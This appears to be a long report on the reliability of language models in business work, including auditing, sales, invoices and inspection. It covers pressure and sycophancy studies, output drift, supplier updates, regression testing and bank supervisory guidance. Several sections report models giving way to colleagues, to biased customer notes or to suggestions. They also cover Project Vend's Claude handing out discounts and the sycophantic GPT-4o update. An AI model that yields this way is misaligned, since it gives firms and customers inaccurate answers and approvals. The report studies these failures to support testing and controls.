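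Nine models each worked through six such cases eight times, producing 432 first estimates. Wang then replied to each estimate with fifteen different messages, each in a separate copy of the conversation, for 6,480 second-turn trials. The main analysis covers the 371 first estimates that matched the evidence. In some messages, the client's chief financial officer, the audit partner in charge or a fellow auditor called the estimate too high or too low without offering new evidence.

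No model yielded significantly to the client's request for a lower estimate, and the estimate fell in only 2 of 371 trials. Auditors worry most about this kind of pressure because setting aside less money makes profits look higher.

Colleagues had more influence. The six GPT-6 and Claude models raised their estimates in 25 per cent of trials when the partner called them too low and in 19 per cent when a fellow auditor did, compared with 4 per cent when a neutral message asked them to confirm or revise. Two open models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, also lowered their estimates for the partner, in 38 of 38 and 43 of 48 trials. The evidence did not support the higher estimates, so they were valid-but-wrong errors. A higher estimate may still look prudent, and the partner who caused the error is also the person most likely to approve it.

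The models yielded less when the challenger hinted at a reward for the human auditor they were assisting. When the client mentioned a job opening, the models referred the matter to a more senior auditor in 611 of 742 trials, compared with 40 of 742 when the client added an irrelevant sentence instead. When the partner mentioned a promotion, the GPT-6 models escalated in 72 per cent of trials, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never did. Professional rules treat a client's job offer as a threat to an auditor's independence but leave the response to a superior's hint largely to the auditor. Wang concludes that the models behave alike where the rules are explicit and differ where the rules leave room for judgement. The experiment tests only one task and fairly polite pressure, and it does not explain why the models differ.

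### A shop that could set its own prices

Firms often leave discounts to an employee's judgement too. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over Slack. According to Anthropic's account, *Project Vend*, employees talked it into handing out many discount codes, and it gave away some items, including a tungsten cube.

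One employee asked why the shop offered a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff. The model called this a good point and announced that it would end the discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. Anthropic suggested that training the model to be helpful had made it too willing to grant requests.

A validator would not have stopped these discounts, because the model had permission to set prices. A limit on the size of each discount, or a rule against selling below cost, would have stopped some of them. The experiment involved one shop, one model that is now old, and customers who enjoyed testing what the model would allow, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere.

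### Claims that are hard to check

Yang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits most of these results. They asked eight models 200 questions with reasoning switched off, then had a scripted user push a wrong answer or a one-sided opinion over the next three messages. By the end, the models had adopted the user's answer in only 1.3 per cent of conversations about easily checked facts.

In tests with logic puzzles, models adopted a user's wrong answer more often when it was harder to check. They did so in 6.4 per cent of conversations when a single clue was enough to refute the answer, and in 48.0 per cent when they had to combine 12 or 16 clues. Most of these concessions came from models that could not solve the puzzle. On the harder puzzles, models gave in in 3.5 per cent of conversations when they could solve the puzzle reliably and 35.5 per cent when they could not. Checking whether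 an order has left the warehouse is similar to checking an easy fact, but working out whether a contract, two amendments and a promise on the telephone entitle a customer to a credit is closer to solving a puzzle with many clues.

More reasoning helped when a question had a correct answer. Yang and colleagues reran Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna at maximum reasoning effort, and neither adopted a wrong answer to any logic or algebra problem. Reasoning helped less with personal choices, which have no correct answer. The eight models had endorsed the user's choice in 77.0 per cent of those conversations, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so about 90 per cent of the time with or without reasoning. A goodwill discount resembles these choices in that no lookup can show that the customer should not have it.

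Emotional appeals and bad arguments worked no better than repetition. Of the final concessions, 84 per cent appeared straight after the user's first push, so limiting how many times a customer can object would prevent few of them.

Jittham (2026), in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, places more emphasis on the extra turns themselves. Six older models, including GPT-4.1 and o3, judged whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine. Asking "Are you sure?" changed 4 to 11 per cent of the verdicts. When the user contradicted the model, average accuracy fell by 6.3 percentage points.

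These figures need caution because some are inconsistent. Jittham reports that 19.4 per cent of verdicts went from right to wrong and 6.1 per cent from wrong to right, which should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, not 6. Jittham also gives the average shift towards judging reviews genuine as 12.8 points, but the results for the six models average 11.2. The study still suggests that asking a model to reconsider can bias its answer, so a supervisor who asks "Are you sure?" as a routine check may turn some correct verdicts into wrong ones.

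### When the sales representative says it is fine

In *Persuaded, Not Informed* (Balakavi, 2026), the user exerts no pressure. The study uses 100 synthetic sales calls from CRMArena-Pro, a Salesforce benchmark. For each call, a model had to decide whether the deal could go ahead and, if not, which of four conditions failed: the customer's budget, the contact's authority to buy, the need for the product, or the timeline.

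Suppose a customer wants nine units of a product, has about $4,000 and needs them installed within a day. The sales representative says the order fits the budget and installation takes a day. But nine units cost $5,399.91 at the list price of $599.99 each, and company policy allows three days to install an order of that size.

The representative called the timeline acceptable in all 100 calls and the budget acceptable in 76. The company's records showed 35 failures of budget or timeline, and the representative had called 31 of these acceptable. A model that read only the transcript accepted 29 of these 31 deals. Balakavi repeated the test with seven models from four developers, including GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and the representative's claims misled them in 87 to 97 per cent of cases.

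Balakavi attributes this to persuasion, but the experiment does not show that the representative's words caused the errors. The transcripts did not contain the price list or the installation policy, so a model might have accepted the same deals without the representative's assurances. Only three failures occurred without any assurance, which is too few for a comparison. A causal test would remove the assurance and leave the rest of the call unchanged, and Balakavi leaves this to future work. Still, the models approved deals with only the word of someone who wanted the sale, when a careful clerk would have asked for the price list.

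Giving the model the price list and the policy did not solve the problem. Across all 100 calls, GPT-4o-mini's strict accuracy, which requires identifying exactly the conditions that failed, fell from 41 to 18 per cent, while the share of its answers that included every real failure rose from 58 to 67 per cent. The model found more of the real problems but also reported many that did not exist. The records made it more likely to object to good and bad deals alike, much as the instruction made Llama less likely to yield.

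A different division of labour worked much better, with GPT-4o-mini reaching 85 per cent strict accuracy. The model extracted the products, quantities, budget and deadline from the call, and still judged authority and need. Ordinary code looked up the prices, multiplied them and applied the installation policy.

Balakavi kept the same extracted facts and changed only what made the budget and timeline decisions, to test whether the code or the narrower questions made the difference.

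| Model | Strict accuracy when the model decides (%) | Strict accuracy when code decides (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 85 |
| o3-mini | 62 | 80 |
| GPT-5 | 64 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76 | 80 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 80 |

The code made a large difference for the weakest model, but for Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.6 the difference was within the margin of error. These two models did most of the sums correctly once they had the facts. For a firm with a strong model, getting the records into the process may therefore matter more than whether the model or the code does the arithmetic.

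The calculation also can't correct errors in the extracted facts. The model that extracts them reads the same optimistic conversation, so if it records the representative's version of the budget instead of the customer's, the code will approve the deal. The policy has to be exact too. Balakavi predicted at least 85 per cent accuracy on a second task, checking quotes against company rules, but no rule that fitted the available data got above about 68 per cent.

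The evidence comes from one type of task with synthetic data. Only 31 deals were contradicted, so the measured rate of 87 per cent is compatible with a true rate from 71 to 95 per cent. Balakavi also works for AmpUp, which sells software built on this method.

### Open contradiction and quiet preference

*The Price of Agreement* (Zhao, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2026) compared an open challenge with a subtler influence, using the same FinanceBench questions about companies' financial reports. GPT-5.2 answered 87 per cent correctly both before and after the user rejected its answer and proposed a wrong one.

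The researchers then left out the argument and added notes to the prompt about the user's beliefs, preferences and past behaviour that pointed towards a wrong answer. GPT-5.2's accuracy fell to 49 per cent. Neutral notes lowered it only to 83 per cent, so the extra text alone does not explain the drop. The model acknowledged the notes' influence in about a quarter of its answers. Accuracy rose to 67 per cent when a second language model first tried to remove the biased notes.

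The effect depended on the model and on how the notes arrived. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 79 per cent when it received them as the result of a tool call. Both the notes and open contradiction lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on FinanceBench. On a second set of financial research tasks, the notes made no difference to its accuracy, but open contradiction cut it from 65 to 44 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also report two different results for some models under the same condition, such as 62 and 45 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

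There is fairly good evidence, from several research groups and from tasks as different as account recovery and auditing, that newer models can withstand an open challenge. It is strongest where a clear rule or a quick lookup settles the matter, and a firm's transaction validation already covers many of those cases. The evidence for subtler influence is weaker, because Zhao and colleagues wrote their notes to contradict the right answer and Balakavi ran no causal test. But GPT-5.2's results show that a model can resist open contradiction in a test and still fail when the same wrong answer is presented as background information.

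Influence is also harder to find afterwards when nobody has openly disagreed with the model. A supervisor can search the conversation logs for customers who disputed an answer, but if the model yielded to a note in the customer's file that he "always expects a discount", there is no dispute to find. Customer-management systems hold many such notes.

### Suggestion in visual inspection

Images add a difficulty because a model cannot check a claim about a scratch by looking up a record. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama et al., 2026) tested five models on pictures such as clock faces, medical slides and geometry problems, using only questions each model had already answered correctly. When the user stated a wrong answer along with the question, GPT-5.4 Mini adopted it 79 per cent of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 60 per cent and Gemini 3 Flash 31 per cent. When the user instead expressed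 great confidence, the rates fell to 18, 14 and 10 per cent. A model that resists open pressure in text may therefore still yield on questions about pictures.

None of those pictures came from a factory, but *MM-SystemOneBias* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) included industrial parts in a broader test of eight decision models, which look at an image and choose from a fixed list of answers instead of writing text. For parts from the MVTec AD collection, adding a short description that contradicted the picture reversed an average of 43 per cent of previously correct verdicts. The same kind of false description changed only 8 per cent of correct answers when the task was to identify a type of document.

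When asked separately whether a description matched its picture, the models rejected 86 per cent of the false descriptions across six kinds of task. Yet with a false description in the prompt, they got 26 per cent of the main decisions wrong. Telling them to examine the image first reduced this to 20 per cent. A closed list of answers evidently does not stop a suggestion from changing a model's answer.

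The apparent source of a claim mattered too. Across all the tasks, a wrong conclusion introduced errors in 13 per cent of previously correct answers when the prompt attributed it to an earlier system, 17 per cent when attributed to a user, and 29 per cent when attributed to a tool. A faulty sensor reading or an outdated database entry might therefore mislead an inspection model more than a colleague's opinion would.

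The wording of a question can have a similar effect. Arunan and colleagues showed a small model a cable and asked whether it had any defects. The model reported exposed, frayed copper wires. It described the same cable as intact when asked to "confirm that there are no major defects". This is a single example, but factory checklists often use that phrasing. Asking a neutral question would be an easy precaution.

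An older detector's verdict can mislead a model when it is given in words, as well as when it is marked on the picture. In *EAGLE*, Peng, Huang and Choi (2026) pass PatchCore's verdict to a vision-language model as a sentence stating that the part is normal or abnormal. They found that a wrong sentence could override the evidence in the picture, even when the model's middle layers were already attending to the real defect. To counter this, they give the image more weight when PatchCore's score is just above the threshold, where its verdict is doubtful.

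The combination scores well mostly because PatchCore does. On the VisA collection, LLaVA-1.5 reached 58.4 per cent accuracy alone and 88.1 per cent with PatchCore's help, while PatchCore alone reached 88.0 per cent. With that help, LLaVA-1.5 also caught almost the same share of defects as PatchCore, which suggests that it mainly repeated the detector's verdict. A manufacturer that wants an independent check should therefore get the vision-language model's verdict before showing it the detector's.

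## Drift in inputs, in models and between repeated runs

After a firm measures how often its chatbot gives in to customers or its inspection model misses a scratch, drift can make those figures out of date. Drift has several causes, and a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

### What can change

One cause is a change in the inputs. When a supplier redesigns its invoices or a factory starts making a new bottle, the software receives images unlike those in its tests. Older systems also had this problem, especially those that used templates. But a VLM's failures are harder to notice, because a VLM will usually return something, while a template that can't find its keyword may return an empty field.

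The correct answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, which statisticians call concept drift. If a shop shortens its refund period from 90 days to 30, the message "I bought this two months ago, can I return it?" needs a different reply. Scripted chatbots also had this problem, and someone had to rewrite the script. If a language-model agent answers from the firm's help page, the firm only has to update that page, but the agent may keep finding the old version if it is still in the search index.

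A supplier can change a rented model, or the servers and software that run it, sometimes without the firm's knowledge. A firm that ran its own classifier did not have this problem.

The same model can also give different outputs for the same input. Researchers often call this output drift, although it is not a change over time. The problem is largely new, because in practice a template or a small classifier on a firm's own computer gives the same answer every time. It also makes the other kinds of drift harder to detect, because a changed answer may be due to chance.

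### An index for changes in the mix

Banks have long used the population stability index (PSI) to check whether the people applying for credit still resemble those on whom the bank built its scoring model. It sorts cases into bins and compares each bin's share now with its share at the time of testing:

PSI = Σ (a − e) ln(a / e)

Here a is the actual share and e is the expected share. The bin adds zero if the shares are equal and a positive amount if they differ in either direction.

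Suppose a chatbot's classifier has three labels. The table compares two later weeks with the shares the firm expected.

| Label | Expected share | Share in week 1 | Adds to PSI | Share in week 2 | Adds to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.022 | 0.30 | 0.102 |
| Refund | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.000 | 0.25 | 0.009 |
| Other | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.041 | 0.45 | 0.203 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.063 | 1.00 | 0.314 |

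A common rule of thumb is that an index below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 should be investigated. The firm would ignore week 1 and look into week 2, when customers may have started asking about something the classifier has no label for. Small samples can cross these limits by chance. With ten labels and 50 messages, the index averages about 0.18 even when nothing has changed.

The index suits a classifier, which has a short, fixed list of labels. A language model's replies are nearly all different, so each would need its own bin. A new reply would have an expected share of zero, so the formula couldn't be calculated. A firm can sort the replies by length, topic or whether the model declined to answer, but the index then detects only changes in those features. It would miss the change if a chatbot started telling customers that they have 90 days to return a sofa instead of 30, because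 the length and topic would stay the same.

The PSI can't detect concept drift even for a classifier. If the refund policy changes and customers keep asking the same questions, the PSI stays near zero while the answers become wrong. Detecting this requires comparing the system's answers with correct ones.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should always produce the same text, but in practice the text often varies between runs.

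The main reason is that a supplier's servers process many customers' requests together, in batches whose size depends on how busy the servers are. The batch size can change the order in which the processor adds up long lists of numbers, and the order affects the result because computers round as they go. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

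Real rounding errors are far smaller, but they can decide which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks. Each later token depends on the earlier ones, so the two replies may then diverge completely. *LLM Output Drift* (Khatchadourian and Franco, 2025) cites an experiment by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, in which a model with 235 billion parameters produced 80 different texts in 1,000 runs of the same prompt at temperature zero. The company also showed that the output becomes exactly repeatable if the order of the calculations no longer depends on the batch size. A firm that rents its model can't make that change itself.

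Developers can often also set a seed, a starting number that makes a program's random choices repeatable, but it doesn't affect rounding. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) recommends recording the seed but not treating it as a guarantee.

### IBM's test of repeated runs

Khatchadourian and Franco, both at IBM, measured output drift on three financial tasks. Five models answered questions about the annual reports of three American banks, wrote database queries, and wrote client summaries with a required disclaimer. Each model did each task 16 times at temperature 0 and 16 times at 0.2, for a total of 480 runs. The table gives the percentage of runs with identical output.

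| Model | Report questions, temperature 0 | Report questions, temperature 0.2 | Database queries, temperature 0 | Client summaries, temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Granite-3-8B | 100 | 87.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.0 | 56.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral-Medium-2505 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 100 | 87.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

Database queries were the most stable task for most of the models, probably because there are fewer natural ways to write a query than to answer a question in prose. The questions about annual reports also depended on a search, which can return the same passages in a different order between runs. Khatchadourian and Franco kept the order constant with explicit tie-breaking rules, which any firm could do.

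They conclude that larger models are inherently less repeatable, and that banks should use models of seven or eight billion parameters for regulated work. The evidence is weak. Only one model had 120 billion parameters, and its behaviour could come from the way it was served. The Thinking Machines result supports this explanation, since a model almost twice as large became repeatable when only its calculations were changed. Granite, one of the two models with perfect scores, is also IBM's own product.

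The test is also strict, because a single changed comma makes two outputs count as different. A bank might accept a reworded sentence if the figures stay the same. A repeatable output can still be wrong, as with the small model that consistently gave every Indian cheque the same date.

### The same decision by a different route

A model acting as an agent may reach the same decision through different steps from one run to the next. *Replayable Financial Agents* analyses 2,957 runs on two sets of invented cases. In one set, the agent had to decide what to do about faulty financial data. Claude Sonnet 4 made the same decision in all three runs on 84 per cent of these cases, but it called the same tools in the same order on only 26 per cent.

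Some of these differences are harmless, such as two lookups in reverse order, but others may matter. In one case with a negative trade price, all three runs produced the decision to quarantine the record, but only the first run called the tool that alerts a person. A test that compared only the decisions would have missed this difference.

The number of runs affects these figures. If an agent makes one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, the chance that k runs all agree is

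0.9^k + 0.1^k

This gives 73 per cent for three runs and 43 per cent for eight. A product will therefore seem more stable if its supplier reports agreement over three runs rather than eight.

*DFAH-Bench* (Khatchadourian, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in July 2026. GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 each worked through 100 cases three times, using the suppliers' default sampling settings. On average, 95.1 and 94.2 per cent of runs, respectively, gave the most common decision for their case. Only 51.5 and 45.0 per cent followed the most common path when the comparison included the agent's inputs to each tool.

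A case in which one of three runs differs still scores 67 per cent agreement, so averages of 94 or 95 per cent are compatible with a changed decision in about 15 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Terra and 17 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. At 17 per cent, Claude Sonnet 5 would be no more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4, which gave a unanimous decision on 83 per cent of cases across the two sets. This comparison is rough because the software around the models differed between the studies.

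In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order in all three runs and always referred the problem to a person. But in the first run it worded one search differently and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. Missing that record didn't change the decision here, but it might in a case where the history supported a different decision.

Two small models run on local computers, Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen 3.5, made the same decisions and took the same steps across eight runs on all the cases with complete records. This agrees with the earlier IBM result for small models, although the task was easier to repeat because every case needed the same four tools. Neither of the later studies tests whether a current large model is repeatable at temperature zero.

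### Changes on the supplier's side

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version began to flatter users and endorse poor ideas. OpenAI started to withdraw it three days later. In May the company explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened the reward that had limited sycophancy. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and released the update.

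A business that checked only the new version's accuracy might have missed the problem for the same reason. To find it, the business would have needed test conversations in which a customer pushes for something the records don't support.

Server faults, not a new model, caused Anthropic's problems in August and September 2025. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) summarises the company's postmortem, which describes three faults. One sent up to 16 per cent of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers, and another inserted stray foreign characters into replies. Khatchadourian and Franco describe the third as an error in the compiled sampling code that appeared only with certain batch sizes. Customers' software and the interface they used to reach the model did not change.

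Anthropic wrote that its evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. It also said that a customer's follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some customers got many bad answers while others got none. A firm's test requests could therefore have gone to a healthy server while its live traffic went to a faulty one.

### Fixed versions and their expiry

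Many suppliers let customers pin a version, which means requesting a dated release of a model instead of the newest one. Pinning protects a firm from an update like OpenAI's but not from serving faults like Anthropic's, because a pinned model still runs on the supplier's servers.

Pinned versions also expire. OpenAI offered GPT-4.5 to developers as a preview in February 2025, announced its withdrawal in April, and shut it off in July. In its documentation that year, Anthropic promised at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. As with Microsoft's document service, the firm has to migrate before the retirement date.

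Sixty days is short for a firm with no tests ready. It would have to gather examples, agree on the right answers, run the new model, adjust the prompts and run everything again. A firm that runs a model on its own computers has no such deadline, but it has to maintain the hardware and serving software itself.

### Contracts, regression sets and gates

Before engineers install a new version of ordinary software, they run a regression set, a collection of cases that worked before and should still work. Chishti and colleagues adapt this routine to rented models in three steps.

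The firm first writes a production contract, which lists what the model must do and how often, for example that every output must match the schema. The firm then groups its test cases by the damage an error could cause. A compatibility gate compares each group's results with the contract and holds back the update if any group doesn't meet it.

The groups matter because the average can improve while results for an important group get worse. Suppose the old model reads 90 of 100 test invoices correctly. The new one fixes nine of the ten failures but misreads six invoices that the old one read correctly, so the score rises to 93. If all six come from the firm's largest supplier, the update could still be bad for the firm.

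Chishti and colleagues tried their method by hand on seven Claude models, with 25 programming prompts and three to five runs of each. Login and database functions stayed fairly stable, but structured output did not. Claude Opus 4.5, for instance, wrapped its results in a layer of data that the prompt had not asked for. They also report that a database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. They suspect an unannounced change by the supplier, but with so few runs, chance could equally explain the difference.

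In a study of GPT-4, the share of generated code that ran directly fell from 52 to 10 per cent between March and June 2023. Much of that fall came from formatting marks that the later version put around its code. The code was not necessarily worse, but any software that passed the output on without removing the marks would have failed.

Format failures like these are easy to test for, and a firm's schema check would stop many of them anyway. Finding output that is correctly formatted but wrong requires test cases with known answers, preferably from the firm's own invoices, conversations or parts. Someone has to establish those answers, which takes much more work than checking a format.

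A new model that passes all 100 invoices in a test could still have a true failure rate as high as 3 per cent, since a model with that rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing them all. At a firm that processes 10,000 invoices a month, that rate would mean 300 monthly errors.

### When the noise is larger than the threshold

A gate also has to distinguish a real change from ordinary variation. Galeone, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Finance Agent?*, measured that variation in an agent that answers questions about companies. The agent came with a public benchmark and used Claude Sonnet 4.5. They ran it seven times on the same 18 questions without changing anything. A second model marked the answers against 149 criteria.

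In seven runs, the agent met 119, 116, 120, 123, 105, 116 and 109 criteria. The best and worst runs differed by twelve percentage points. Marking explains little of this difference, because the marking model assessed each criterion three times and almost always gave the same result. One recurring fault was reading the accounts for the wrong year, which the agent did for Amazon in six of the seven runs and for three other companies in only some runs.

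Galeone and colleagues used optimisation software that accepts a change if it raises the pass rate by at least one point in a single run. They compared five pairs of consecutive runs of the unchanged agent. In two pairs, the pass rate rose by more than one point, so the software would have accepted a change that did nothing. In the other three, it fell by more than one point, so a gate that blocked falls of that size would have blocked the unchanged agent.

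Repeating the test reduces the problem. On these figures, a firm would have to run the old and new versions about six times each before a five-point difference exceeded the usual range of chance variation. At roughly $32 a run, that would cost about $380, which is cheap for a bank. But the cost rises with the number of questions and the number of prompts compared. The variation may also be larger or smaller on another task.

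A fixed test set also becomes less useful as it is reused. When the software tried to make the agent more accurate, it largely fitted the agent to the 18 questions it had worked with. The agent's score rose 14 points on those questions, but only 1.5 points, well within the noise, on nine questions that Galeone and colleagues had kept back.

The test set becomes outdated even if nobody tunes to it, because suppliers redesign their invoices and the firm changes its policies. After a policy change, the recorded answer to an old case may be wrong, so a model that answers correctly is marked as failing. The firm therefore has to keep adding recent cases and removing old ones, and should hold some back from the people who write the prompts. It then needs to rerun the old model on the new set, because scores on different sets aren't comparable.

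### Testing the whole system

A new model can also disrupt parts of the system that nobody has changed. For example, it may word its searches differently and so retrieve different pages. Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarks Are Not Validation* that banks should test the whole application, including its documents, search, tools, permissions and handovers to staff. They would treat a new model, prompt, search index or tool description as a controlled change that requires new tests of accepted cases, known failures and high-risk situations. They base this position on their consulting work and report no measurements of their own.

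To find the cause of a failure, they recommend replacing one part at a time. Suppose a support agent starts quoting the wrong refund period after a migration. The firm can give the new model the correct help page directly. If the model then answers correctly, the search was at fault. Otherwise, the problem is in the model or its instructions.

Galeone and colleagues provide some evidence for looking beyond the model. They sorted 20 failures of their finance agent by who could fix them, and assigned 13 to the agent's instructions, 3 to its tools and 4 to the model. This breakdown depends heavily on definitions, though. When they asked other language models to locate the same faults, the answer was the agent's model in 66 of 80 cases, often because it had not followed an instruction it already had.

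### Running two versions side by side

Before switching to a new model version, a firm can run it in shadow mode, where it receives the same live inputs as the old version but the business acts only on the old version's output. This avoids relying on stale test cases because the inputs are current.

Shadow mode suits document reading and inspection. The old and new models read the same invoice, software compares the fields, and staff examine only the differences. Some differences will be random, so the firm should also run the old model twice on a sample to see how often its results change. If they change on 2 per cent of invoices, and the old and new models differ on 3 per cent, the update has probably changed little.

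Such a comparison will not reveal errors that both versions make. If both read a smudged total as the same plausible figure, nobody will check the invoice. Two models from the same supplier may well make the same errors.

Conversations are harder to test this way. If the new model replies differently, the customer's next message no longer fits, because it answers what the old model wrote. The new model also can't issue a refund during the test, so the test can't show what would happen afterward. Payzun and colleagues therefore recommend canary releases as well, in which a small share of real customers get the new version first. This is a realistic test, but any errors it reveals have already reached those customers.

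Shadow mode and canary releases both require the old version to be available. After that version's retirement date, a firm that finds a serious fault in the new one can't simply switch back.

### What bank supervisors ask for

Banks have had formal guidance on models since well before LLMs. In April 2026 the American banking agencies replaced their main guidance, which dated from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) recommends that banks validate models, normally before first use, and monitor them as products, customers and markets change. It applies the same principles to models from outside suppliers, even when the supplier keeps the code and data secret.

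A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". If a bank replaced a statistical fraud model with a language model, the guidance would therefore no longer cover the system. The agencies still expect the bank to determine suitable controls through its own risk management. The guidance is not binding, but supervisors can act against unsafe practices.

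In June, The Daily Record (2026) reported that the three agencies planned to formally ask banks about their use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. One of them, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), went further on 4 November with a bulletin, *Super Intelligence* (2026), that introduced a framework for the examiners who inspect banks. The OCC now calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order.

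In the framework, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, regardless of how advanced the technology is. It gives the example of a simple rule-based agent that can start payments, which may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. On this view, a bank would test a model update more thoroughly for an agent that issues refunds than for one that summarises meetings.

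According to *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, banks may adapt the scope and frequency of their checks to how fast a system changes, how much its outputs vary and how much it relies on models that a supplier keeps updating. Monitoring may cover rare, harmful events as well as average performance. The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to the summary.

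Khatchadourian and Franco labelled their least repeatable model "non-compliant", but neither of these American documents makes identical output an enforceable standard. A bank has to decide for itself how much variation it can accept and which supplier changes should trigger new tests. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties that depend on a system's purpose, so a model that helps assess creditworthiness may face stricter duties than an internal assistant. Payzun and colleagues note that a provisional agreement of May 2026 would postpone some of the duties for high-risk systems.

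## What transaction validation and rule checks catch and miss

Checks on entries to the system of record test only the entry itself, regardless of what caused an error. The same checks apply to an invented order number, a refund granted under pressure and a date that an invoice reader began to misread after an update. A firm can therefore work out in advance which errors each check will stop.

### The checks, from weak to strong

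Most rows of the table refer to one invoice for 100 steel brackets at 10 euros each, with a net amount of 1,000 euros, VAT of 200 and a total of 1,200. The last row refers to a support agent that pays refunds.

| Check | What it tests | An error it stops | A valid-but-wrong error it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether software can read the output as a record | A record with a missing bracket | A complete record with the wrong supplier |
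| Schema | Required fields and data types | "Next Friday" in a date field | The invoice date in the field for the due date |
| Presence in the source | Whether each value appears in the document | An invented purchase-order number | The delivery-note number entered as the order number |
| Arithmetic | Whether the amounts add up | A total of 1,020 | Correct amounts recorded in dollars instead of euros |
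| Check digits | Whether the digits of a code fit together | A product code with one misread digit | The correct code of a different product |
| Purchase order and receipt | Whether the firm ordered and received the goods | A bill for 100 brackets when 80 arrived | A match with another open order for 100 brackets |
| Permissions and limits | Whether this user may take this action for this amount | A refund of 5,000 euros when the limit is 200 | A refund of 150 euros to the wrong customer |

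The checks generally get stronger as they use more information that the model did not write. A syntax check uses only the model's output, while the match with the order and the receipt uses one record from the purchasing department and another from the warehouse. Permissions and limits come last because they cap what a mistake can cost rather than test whether the firm owes a refund.

The last digit of a 13-digit product barcode is a check digit, chosen so that multiplying the digits alternately by 1 and 3 and adding the results gives a multiple of ten. Misreading any single digit breaks this rule, as does swapping two neighbouring digits, unless they differ by five, as 2 and 7 do. But every genuine barcode passes, so the check does not catch a model copying the code from the line below.

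### Counting the errors that get through

A check's value depends on which errors a system makes. For each type of error, multiply how often it occurs by the share that the checks miss, then add the results:

errors that pass = Σ frequency × (1 − detection rate)

The figures in this example are invented. A firm replaces an older invoice reader with a foundation model and keeps its existing checks, which catch 90 per cent of garbled values but only 20 per cent of wrong values that look plausible.

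| | Older reader: errors made (% of invoices) | Older reader: errors that pass (%) | Foundation model: errors made (%) | Foundation model: errors that pass (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled values | 3.5 | 0.35 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Plausible errors | 0.5 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 1.20 |
| Total | 4.0 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.25 |

The new system makes half as many errors, but the number that reach the accounts undetected rises from 75 to 125 per 10,000 invoices. The firm might not notice, because the checks reject only 0.75 per cent of invoices instead of 3.25 per cent, which looks like a large improvement.

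The result depends on the assumptions. If the new model made plausible errors on fewer than 0.875 per cent of invoices, undetected errors would fall. The firm could also keep them at the old level by improving its checks until they caught about 53 per cent of plausible errors. To find out how many errors go undetected, it has to compare a sample of the invoices that passed with the originals by hand, because the rejection log does not contain these errors.

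Adding checks helps only if they catch different errors. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) describes the escape rate of a layered system as the product of the miss rates of its independent layers. Two checks that each miss 20 per cent of a certain error would together miss 4 per cent. But a refund to the wrong customer passes the syntax, schema and limit checks every time, so the escape rate for that error is still 100 per cent.

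### Correct format, wrong value

A firm can use constrained decoding to prevent the model from writing a badly formed record, instead of rejecting the record once it is finished. Software turns the schema into rules about which tokens may come next. At each step it excludes every token that would break the schema, and the model picks from the rest.

Restricting the model's output to a schema guarantees the format but can force a guess. Suppose an invoice gives no due date. Without a schema, the model would write "not stated" with a probability of 60 per cent, one date with 25 per cent and another with 15 per cent. If the schema allows only dates, the software removes the first option, and the probabilities of the two dates rise to 62.5 and 37.5 per cent. The record then contains a correctly formatted date that was not on the invoice. The firm can avoid this by allowing the field to be empty.

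Current models follow schemas well. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and compared each value in the answer with the correct one. GPT-5.4, which came first overall, returned a record that fitted the schema 99.3 per cent of the time. But only 79.8 per cent of its values were right, and only 46.9 per cent of its records had every value right.

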